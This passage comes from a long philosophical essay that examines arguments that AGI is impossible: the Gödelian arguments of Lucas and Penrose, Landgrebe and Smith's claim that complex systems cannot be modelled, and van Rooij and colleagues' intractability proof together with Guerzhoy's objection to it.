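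Lucas is right about this part of the logic. Turing's point about other machines defends only the weaker claim that, for each task, some machine can do it, whereas Lucas is attacking the claim that a single machine can do them all. Turing's remark about human error is a stronger objection to Lucas's argument, because step 3 requires people to be right about G whichever machine the mechanist names.

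### Can people see that the sentence is true?

Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, a person must also know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the standard response and describes the idea that people can always see whether a formal system is consistent as highly implausible.

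Even great logicians can't always tell whether a formal system is consistent. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorem would not apply to a system Church had devised. Two other logicians later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

Anyone who could always see whether a formal system is consistent could have settled Goldbach's conjecture immediately, yet mathematicians failed to settle it for centuries. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose we add it to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, there is a counterexample that simple arithmetic can verify, which contradicts the new axiom, so the system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent.

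Lucas argues that people can reasonably assert their own consistency. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replies that an inconsistent system will prove anything, while people reject most statements and withdraw a belief when they notice that it leads to a contradiction. He compares human mistakes to the occasional malfunction of a machine.

This is a fair description of people, but it could also describe a machine. A computer can perfectly run a program that prints false statements, and a program can check its statements and withdraw some of them. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that mathematicians also have to choose their assumptions, which they do fallibly and without precise rules. The paper finds no reason why a machine could not do this too, and the theorem does not rule it out.

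Even someone who knew their own reasoning was consistent might not recognise F as a description of it. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that he could be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one.

*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a 2025 essay that argues against AGI, restates Lucas's argument more carefully. It considers an ideal mathematician who never says a program will run forever when it will actually halt. If this mathematician can recognise that a machine never makes that mistake either, the mathematician can correctly conclude that a particular program will run forever, a conclusion the machine never reaches. The essay acknowledges that this depends on strong assumptions about ideal insight, which a mechanist can reject. Real mathematicians make mistakes, so the argument applies to them only with some further reason to think their mistakes don't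 matter.

### Penrose's versions

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that mathematicians judge truth by an insight that no algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, can capture. If they used an algorithm they knew to be reliable, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) restates this argument in terms of programs.

Suppose program A takes two numbers, *q* and *n*, and stops only if program number *q* would run forever when given *n*. Another program, number *k*, takes a single number *n* and runs A on (*n*, *n*). When given *k*, it runs A on (*k*, *k*). If A stopped, program *k* would stop too. But A stops on (*k*, *k*) only if program *k* runs forever on *k*, so A can't stop. We therefore know that program *k* runs forever on *k*, even though A can't establish this by stopping.

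We learned it only by assuming that A is sound. Penrose therefore concludes that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but does not think it threatens AI. People may use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound, which would be unsurprising if the algorithm were as complicated as a brain.

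Penrose tries to rule this out by arguing that people could check the algorithm's axioms and rules one by one, since they would be unlikely to rely on rules that seemed doubtful. But a simulated brain or a neural network is not built from axioms and rules. Chalmers notes that mathematicians can convert any such program into a formal system, but a single "rule" in that system may be as complicated as the original program.

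In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) grants that an algorithm of this kind is logically possible but considers it far-fetched. He argues that our ancestors didn't need advanced mathematics, so it is hard to see why natural selection would have given them an algorithm for it. He thinks evolution favoured a general ability to understand. A mechanist can agree, because a general ability could still be computable.

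Penrose also argues that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it, even if its final program was too complicated to follow. But engineers can know exactly how they trained a neural network and still not know whether everything it asserts is true.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Let "I am F" mean that F captures every method of mathematical proof that people can use.

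1. If I am F, then F is sound, because our methods of proof are sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, if I am F.
4. I worked this out from the assumption "I am F", so F′ should be able to work it out as well.
5. But if F′ is sound, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F.

Chalmers thinks this is a much better argument than Lucas's, but he rejects the assumption in step 1 that we know our own reasoning to be sound. He shows that certainty about one's own consistency causes trouble even for a reasoner that is not a computer. Let B(S) mean that the reasoner believes S. Suppose the reasoner can do arithmetic, is aware of its own beliefs and knows that it draws simple inferences from them. Gödel's method then gives a sentence H for which

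H ↔ not B(H).

If the reasoner believed H, it would believe both that it believes H and that it doesn't, which is a contradiction. The reasoner can work this out, and because it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe H. But that conclusion amounts to H, so the reasoner now believes H and has contradicted itself. Since nothing here assumes that the reasoner is a machine, Chalmers concludes that the false assumption in Penrose's argument is that we know we are sound.

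Penrose answers that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner makes only statements about whether particular programs run forever. Gödel sentences are equivalent to statements of this kind, but H is not. Penrose imagines an uncomputable device that always gets such statements right, and points out that it could believe in its own reliability without contradicting itself.

The imaginary device shows that something uncomputable could consistently trust itself, but not that people are like it. A mechanist can still say that our methods of proof are sound but that we have no guarantee they are. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), the philosopher Peter Koellner has argued that Penrose's reasoning probably has unresolvable logical problems, even if we assume that people are sound.

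Penrose treats individual mathematicians' mistakes as unimportant because mathematicians can correct them. In his view, they are all aiming at an ideal of correct proof that no algorithm captures, and he asks how a computer could get closer to such an ideal. A simple program can do something similar. It starts by labeling every program as one that runs forever, then runs them all a little at a time and changes the label of any that stops. Each label eventually becomes correct and stays correct, although no Turing machine can print a list of exactly the programs that run forever. The program has no general way to determine whether a label it hasn't changed will need correcting later.

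In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind* but didn't think they were enough to defeat its case. Like Penrose, he finds it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, though he says Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that conviction. His own reason is that mathematicians find proofs by insight and inspired guesswork instead of mechanically listing every possible proof. A machine might still reach the same theorems in another way.

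Feferman also disputes the claim that we can recognise a Gödel sentence as true only by understanding what a system is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Logicians can sometimes show that a doubtful system is consistent if another system, which they have better reason to trust, is consistent. This is ordinary mathematical work and requires no special ability to see consistency directly.

### From mathematics to physics

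Penrose regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so he concludes that some process in it must be uncomputable, contrary to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He expects that a future theory joining quantum physics to the physics of larger objects will describe this process. He suggests that it takes place in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells.

Penrose admits that nobody has discovered this theory. Like Deutsch, he thinks physicists could learn that nature is uncomputable only from a theory that had passed other tests, just as they once inferred from the success of Newton's theory that the world was deterministic. Meanwhile, as Chalmers points out, someone who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable.

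In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss, with two co-authors, tried to derive uncomputable physics from Gödel's theorem more directly. Their paper, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, treats a final theory of physics as a formal system that would have to generate space and time by calculation. Such a theory would leave some facts about the world unproved, so they conclude that a complete account of nature needs "non-algorithmic understanding" and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

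This conclusion doesn't follow, because a computer can simulate a system without being able to answer every question about its future. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A laptop can compute each step exactly. But people can build a working computer out of these cells, so no program can determine for every pattern whether it will eventually die out.

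Likewise, a computer might be able to reproduce a brain's activity from one moment to the next even if no algorithm could determine whether that brain would ever think a certain thought.

### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number equations. Suppose some consistent system F proves exactly the statements about whole numbers that people could ever prove. Then F's Gödel sentence is true, but no person could ever prove it. Logicians have since shown that every such sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solution.

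Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. He thought that human reason would be irrational if it could ask questions it could never answer, but he recognised that this was a philosophical view and that his theorems did not settle the question. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he also considered that the mind might be equivalent to a finite machine that cannot fully understand its own workings.

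The second alternative would limit people too, so it would not prevent machines from matching them. The first depends on what it would mean for a mind to be a finite machine, and Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who observed that this isn't obvious. Even if a Turing machine could represent a mind's ability to prove theorems, it would still be unclear how it represented that ability.

*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* restates Gödel's choice for reasoners that may revise their statements, as people do. It argues that if human reasoning is computable in this broader sense, the only plausible way to reconcile that with incompleteness is to accept an absolute limit on human reason.

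### Which mathematical work would be beyond a machine?

Lucas admits that the question on which a machine fails is "niggling, even trivial". If he is right, a machine still has no trouble with ordinary theorems. Feferman reports that mathematicians can carry out most everyday mathematics in fairly weak formal systems. All the mathematics used in science seems to fit into a system no more doubtful than Peano arithmetic. A computer can work in these systems too.

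Mathematicians sometimes need stronger axioms. Goodstein's theorem, a statement about sequences of whole numbers, is an example. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and in 1982 two other mathematicians showed that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are not enough to prove it. But a machine can also use the axioms that Goodstein's proof requires.

Machines might still be unable to keep choosing new axioms without ever making a mistake. Feferman notes that no algorithm fixed in advance can carry the process of adding Gödel sentences through all its possible stages. But nobody has shown that people can do this either. Mathematicians disagree about some proposed axioms, and a machine could also propose axioms, study their consequences and sometimes be mistaken.

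In *Between The Motion And The Act*, a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) objects that a person produces only a finite number of statements in a lifetime, so some program could produce exactly the same ones. Penrose replies that a program with stored answers to every possible question would be hopelessly large, like the table of typed replies imagined earlier. He adds that whoever wrote it would need to understand mathematics to get the answers right, but neither problem makes such a program logically impossible.

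The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* says that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. But Lucas thought that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own and answer Gödel's question correctly. He would not have called it a machine, because its behaviour would no longer follow from the workings of its parts. An engineer who built such a system would still have made an artefact that could do what people do.

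The task that Lucas sets also has a practical problem. A machine's Gödel sentence has to include a description of the machine. On the earlier estimate, an emulation of a human brain might take up to 2.6 petabytes, or 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> characters. Someone reading 20 characters a second without a break would need about four million years to read it. A much shorter description might exist, but the reader would still have to know the system was consistent before accepting the sentence as true.

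## Is human intelligence too complex to be modelled?

Another mathematical argument against AGI is about what anyone can describe in equations, whereas the arguments from Gödel are about what a machine can prove. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, give the fullest statement of it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). In simplified form, they argue as follows.

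1. A machine with human-level intelligence would have to run a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
2. To write the emulation, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Faster computers would not help, because step 3 is about the model, not the machine that runs it. Landgrebe and Smith extend the conclusion well below human level and think that no machine will ever have the general abilities of a crow. They accept that everything in a brain obeys the laws of physics, and deny only that we can use those laws to predict what a brain will do.

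"Complex" is a technical term here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can capture in explicit equations. A review of the book, Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets out its seven marks of a complex system:

- Its parts, and the kinds of parts it has, change over time.
- Different parts interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it at once.
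- It is non-ergodic, a term explained below.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so small differences can grow into large ones.

### A bet that pays on average and ruins most players

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith published a defence of the book that puts most of the weight on the fourth mark. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once. For a quantity *X* that changes with time *t*, this means

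lim<sub>*T*→∞</sub> (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*].

The left side is the average along a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense, since a thousand rolls of one die and one roll each of a thousand dice both average about 3.5. A marble rolling in a tray with a wall down the middle is not ergodic, because it stays on the side where it started, so its average position depends on its starting side.

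Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a player flips a fair coin, and his wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if he wins and by 0.6 if he loses. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of about 5 per cent a round, because √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

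The gap becomes enormous if each player starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds.

| Rounds won out of 100 | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 50, the typical result | £0.52 |
| 56, the fewest that avoid a loss | £126 |
| 70 | £47 million |
| Average over all players | £13,150 |

About 86 per cent of players lose money. Only about one in 25,000 wins 70 rounds or more, and a few very lucky players like these raise the average. Someone who followed a thousand players would probably never see one and would greatly underestimate the average.

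This is a good warning against trusting averages, but the bet is easy to model, and a few lines of code can simulate it exactly. We can also work out how to play it well. A player who stakes only a quarter of his wealth each round multiplies his wealth by 1.125 if he wins and by 0.9 if he loses, so he typically gains about 0.6 per cent a round and has £186 after 100 rounds.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the bet is too simple to represent real complex systems. I think they are right, but it means that being non-ergodic is not what makes a system impossible to model. They also say that any one of the seven marks is enough to make a system complex. By that standard, the few lines of program are a complex system, and a computer runs them easily.

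### What can a machine learn from a changing world?

The argument about machine learning starts from the way developers train a network. They adjust the network *f* to make its average error on *n* examples small:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is an example, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the desired answer, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from that answer. This error reliably predicts later performance only if the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution is always changing and no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

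Conversation is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples. After a few exchanges there are more ways a conversation could have gone than stars in the galaxy, and they conclude that nobody can collect a representative sample. Hastings (2024) points out in *In Our Own Image* that their book appeared only a few months before ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith replied that ChatGPT changed nothing, because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material. In their 2026 paper they also criticise benchmarks, though they grant that bad tests would not prove AGI impossible.

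They are right that a low training error guarantees nothing once the distribution has changed. How much worse a network performs depends on the change. Suppose a network makes mistakes in 2 per cent of familiar cases, and one case in ten is now of a new kind. Its error rate stays at 2 per cent if everything it learned carries over to the new cases, but rises to 11.8 per cent if it gets all of them wrong. The theory alone isn't enough to predict which of these rates the network will be closer to.

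The bet shows that a program's success can depend on which quantity it learns from. The sums players hold keep changing, so a program trained only on the sums from the first ten rounds would fail by round 100, when most of the sums would be new to it. The ratio of each sum to the one before is always 1.5 or 0.6, so a program trained on those ratios would encounter no new values however long the game went on.

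To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith need to show either that human affairs contain no patterns stable enough to learn from or that no machine could find those patterns. The first claim can't be true, because experience makes people better at their jobs. Their point about conversation has the same weakness, since children learn to talk after hearing only a tiny fraction of all possible conversations. Landgrebe and Smith have not proved that machines couldn't find the patterns people learn from.

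### Two arguments for AGI that they reject

Some people who think AGI is possible appeal to the universal approximation theorem, the result mentioned earlier about the functions that a large enough network can approximate. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith give, the network has one layer of units between its inputs and its outputs. It computes

*g*(*x*) = *C* σ(*Ax* + *b*),

where *A*, *b* and *C* contain the adjustable weights and σ is a fixed curve applied to each unit's input. The theorem holds for any continuous σ that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any permitted error ε, there are then enough units and suitable weights to keep *g*(*x*) within ε of *f*(*x*) over the whole range.

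This works roughly the way a bar chart can approximate a curve. With a single input, two units can together make one bar, and enough narrow bars will closely match any continuous curve. A hundred bars might be enough for one input, but with ten inputs, an equally fine grid has 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, cells. Much smaller networks can approximate many functions, but this example shows how a theorem can prove that a network exists even if nobody could build it.

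Landgrebe and Smith have three objections. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights. It covers a bounded range of inputs, while the world keeps producing new kinds of input. It also assumes a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that human behaviour is one, since the same person can respond differently to the same words on another day.

The third objection is the weakest, because a person's history can be counted as part of the input. What someone says today may depend in a regular way on today's question and everything that came before it. Many language models already take the earlier part of a conversation as input for this reason. But a function that takes a whole life as input is no easier to learn, and the first two objections still apply. The theorem therefore does not show that AGI is possible, though the failure of this one argument does not show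 that AGI is impossible.

The other argument they reject is the one from physics, that a universal computer could simulate a brain because it could simulate any finite physical system. Their main reply, as noted earlier, is that nobody can obtain the description that such a simulation would have to start from. In quantum mechanics an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to

*U*(*t*) = e<sup>−i*Ht*/ħ</sup>,

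where *H* describes the energies and interactions of all its parts and ħ is a constant of nature. For a brain, *H* would have to cover some 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and a brain is not isolated from its surroundings anyway.

All of that is true, but researchers who emulate brains don't begin with particles. The success of the fruit fly model described earlier shows that a model can predict some of what a brain does without information about the state of the brain's particles, though it doesn't show that a model of neurons would be enough for human thought.

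Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course among many, and would not help predict an open world. This standard seems too high to me, since a person is also one brain following one course and cannot fully predict the world. If a simulated person handled new situations as well as the original, the machine would have done everything AGI requires.

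### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. They argue that modelling human intelligence is mathematically impossible, and give the halting problem as another example of this kind. Their example of technical impossibility was controlled nuclear fusion that releases more energy than it takes. In December 2022, a few months after their book appeared, a Californian laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid.

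William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who also works at Buffalo, thinks the book shows at most that modelling a brain is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. We can prove that no program solves the halting problem, because assuming that one does leads to a contradiction. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds no such proof in the book. He says its evidence supports the claim that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, but its conclusion requires that there can't be one.

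Landgrebe and Smith do offer some support for the second claim. They say the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never be developed. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong about future mathematics.

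They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would violate conservation of energy, but nobody has named a law of physics or mathematics that a working model of human intelligence would violate.

The definition of a complex system is also a problem. In one passage the book describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to build reliable technology. Rapaport remarks that this makes them impossible to model almost by definition. Step 3 of the argument is then trivially true, and step 4, that the brain is such a system, assumes the point in dispute.

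If the seven marks define complexity instead, step 4 is more plausible, though Simon doubts that anyone knows how chaotic a healthy brain is. Step 3 then needs a proof, and there seem to be counterexamples. A laptop can exactly compute the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells, but Simon suggests that its patterns may have all seven marks when viewed from inside the simulated world. He also points to neural networks during training, when their weights change. Training is non-ergodic because a network can get stuck in a poor solution that depends on where it started.

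Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only imitate some of what complex systems do. That may be fair for the marks that involve physical forces or a supply of energy, since simulating a force does not produce one. It is less convincing for the other marks, since a network that gets stuck during training, for example, really is stuck.

The two sides disagree about a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek that Landgrebe and Smith's book relies on. Rapaport quotes the textbook as saying that "complex systems are algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answer that it means processes that follow rules in nature, and that nobody can work out those rules in full. If so, the textbook is no evidence that computers can model brains, but it doesn't show that they can't.

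### Does AGI need a copy of a brain?

The other weak point is step 1, the claim that AGI requires an emulation of the brain. Rapaport uses "emulate" to mean doing something exactly the way the original does it, and "simulate" to mean getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods. AGI needs only simulation. People also vary, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

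Simon's example of hurricanes is similar to that of the weather in Bergen. A model can behave as hurricanes generally do without predicting to the minute when a particular one will reach land. Simon thinks exact prediction may matter to people who hope to live on as a computer copy of themselves, but an engineer who wants AGI doesn't need it.

Landgrebe and Smith deny asking for a perfect copy. They say their claim is that we have no idea how to model intelligence at any level of exactness. They give the example of a parrot that runs into an unfamiliar problem while looking for food and solves it at once, without trial and error, and nobody can explain how.

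The book sometimes sets a higher standard than this reply suggests. For self-driving cars, it requires the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that the sensible comparison is the number of serious accidents.

The book officially requires a model that is "adequate and synoptic". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) explains this as a model whose predictions are accurate enough to be reliable for the purpose at hand. That standard is reasonable, but it makes a model's adequacy depend on the purpose. A weather model may be good enough for deciding whether to hang out the washing but useless for planning a wedding next summer. We therefore have to find out by trying whether a model is good enough for a given human task, and we can't settle it in advance from the seven marks.

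Rapaport also asked what turbulence, one of the book's standard examples, has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith answer that blood flows turbulently in the vessels that supply the brain, and that the brain's electrical activity also has turbulent features. Nobody can predict the exact course of a turbulent flow. But the reply about noise applies here too. The fine pattern of a turbulent flow never repeats, so nothing that people do reliably can depend on it. A model would have to get the overall blood supply about right, and perhaps the general character of the electrical activity. That may be hard, but it is much easier than predicting the flow in every detail.

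### How does a brain cope?

Landgrebe and Smith accept that people deal successfully with a world full of complex systems. The 2026 paper says that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that intelligence is this ability. So the brain either has an adequate model of those processes or manages without one.

Simon poses a dilemma about what it means to cope. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, people don't cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. If it means getting by with rough approximations, people do cope, but a computer using rough approximations might too. Computer models of hurricanes are imperfect, but they are arguably our best means of dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the argument Simon criticises is not theirs, and agree that it is flawed as he states it. They still hold that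 people cope in a way that no computer can.

Catching a ball is a simple case of coping without a full model. A fielder doesn't know the ball's speed or spin, and he can't calculate its path. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that he doesn't need to. If the ball has horizontal speed *u* and the fielder is standing where it will land, then without air resistance the angle α at which he looks up at it satisfies

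tan α = *gt*/(2*u*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time since the ball was hit. So tan α rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over his head and he should run back. If its rise slows, he should run forward. By correcting himself as he goes, he can reach the ball without ever predicting where it will come down, and a robot with a camera could follow the same rule.

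Correction also weakens another of the book's arguments, which Rapaport quotes, that any approximation to a complex system must fail because its errors grow exponentially. Errors grow this way when the machine makes one prediction and never checks it against the world. If an error grows tenfold every second, a machine that checks ten times a second lets it grow by only 26 per cent between checks.

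Catching balls is a familiar task, and Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with new ones. But a brain has preparation for new situations too. Natural selection shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and it has been learning since birth. All of this preparation came from the past, so if nothing learned from the past could prepare a system for a changing world, brains would fail as well.

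Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a living brain keeps changing, whereas a machine has a fixed set of possible states and so can never evolve in the same way. But even a single gigabyte of memory has about 10<sup>2,400,000,000</sup> possible states, more than any machine could pass through before the stars burn out. The brain probably has a finite number of distinguishable states too, for the reasons given earlier. A program can also keep learning while in use, though the number of possible states doesn't determine whether it can learn as well as a person.

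Step 2 is doubtful too. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can make a machine do what they want only if a mathematical model lets them predict its behaviour. Yet they have also said that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, and that engineers can test a machine without such a model.

People have even produced useful complex systems without a model. Shepherds had no equations for a dog's brain, but by choosing which dogs to breed they produced dogs that can gather a scattered flock on an unfamiliar hillside. Training a neural network is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes that reduce the error. The comparison is limited because the shepherds started with wolves, which already had working brains and knew how to hunt in a pack. Engineers seeking human-level ability have to search a far larger space of possible programs, and that might take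 too long to be practical.

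## Is it computationally intractable to learn human-like behaviour from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues claimed to have proved that any method of finding a program that behaves like a person from examples of human behaviour would need an astronomical amount of time or data. They grant that such a program could exist. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who attempts the search under ideal conditions. They aim it at people who predict that AGI is inevitable and close.

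### What Dr Ingenia has to do

Dr Ingenia collects pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it. A situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of the same kind. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*<sub>*s*</sub> would be fitting in situation *s*, so a random choice is fitting with probability |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*|. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, for which

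Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The program only has to choose a fitting behaviour more often than chance by a small margin ε(*n*), and the method for finding it only has to succeed with some small probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ may shrink as the length of the situations, *n*, grows, but no faster than 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed *d*. If two of eight behaviours are fitting, chance is 25 per cent. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the program then only has to be right 25.01 per cent of the time, and the method may fail 9,999 times out of 10,000.

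Dr Ingenia also has error-free data, can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and knows that a good enough program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that every candidate program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies only in finding a good enough one. They reason that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be worse for real engineers.

A problem is tractable here if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. For *n* = 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second to do *n*<sup>3</sup> steps and about 40 trillion years to do 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

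### The proof

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by a reduction. They show that a fast way of solving it would also give a fast way of solving another problem, one they already have reason to think is hard. For example, anyone who can square numbers can multiply them, because

*ab* = [(*a* + *b*)<sup>2</sup> − (*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>]/4.

If somebody proved that multiplication was slow, it would follow that squaring was slow too.

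Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* binary digits and *y* is a single digit, and promises that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of length at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- No program of length at most *k*, however slow, predicts *y* with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup>, where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

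For *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.9, the second case allows an advantage of about one part in 10<sup>19</sup> over a coin toss. The task is to work out which case holds. This can be hard because a short program can scramble *x* so thoroughly that *y* looks random to anyone who doesn't know the program, much as good encryption scrambles a message.

The reduction then goes as follows.

1. Suppose some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
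2. Give M the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if each *x* were a situation and each *y* a person's behaviour.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh pairs, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the perfect program exists, because otherwise no program could do so. If it doesn't, the perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist, because M would have found something better than chance.
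5. M would therefore give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. There is no such solution, so there is no such M.

Running M repeatedly makes up for its unreliability. If M succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that 50,000 attempts all fail is below 1 per cent.

The last step depends on an unproven assumption. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions one can check quickly. (One such problem is finding a delivery route shorter than 100 km through a list of addresses, since anyone can add up the length of a proposed route.) Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast solutions. Because the reduction uses random samples and may occasionally give a wrong answer, it needs the slightly stronger assumption that no fast *randomised* method solves them. Most computer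 scientists believe this, so the assumption is not a good reason to reject the intractability proof.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds the flaw in step 2. He explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that M was supposed to be a method for learning how people behave, but step 2 gives it pairs that may have nothing to do with people. M might not work on those pairs, since a method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless at breaking codes.

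The appendix to the proof closes this gap by requiring M to learn "regardless of the distribution", as long as a fast program could have generated the pairs. The reduction then works. But the problem it shows to be hard is no longer that of learning human behaviour. It is that of learning any pattern at all that a fast program can produce, and Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such patterns can't feasibly be learned. If *D* stands for the source of the pairs, the proof establishes

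∀M ∃*D*: M fails on *D*,

whereas the claim about AGI would need

∀M: M fails on *D*<sub>human</sub>.

Data from human behaviour has a particular structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, just as photographs of the world contain edges, surfaces and objects. One can therefore rule out in advance a great many possible sources of data that lack this kind of structure.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would establish too much. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. If one replaces "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", every step of the proof still holds, and learning to classify ImageNet comes out as intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same substitution works for telling bright images from dark ones, which is clearly tractable because the rule is only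 whether the average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof therefore can't be rescued by supposing that the ImageNet network somehow succeeded at an intractable task.

Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that sorting photographs is a narrow task, while people cope with an unlimited variety of situations. They do say that the theorem applies to abilities such as language and reasoning because these are general in this way. But the proof doesn't use that generality, so the difference can't explain why the theorem should hold for human behaviour and not for sorting photographs.

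### Hard problems with easy cases

The proof concerns worst-case hardness. A problem is hard in this sense if no fast method solves *every* case of it, though particular cases may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together.

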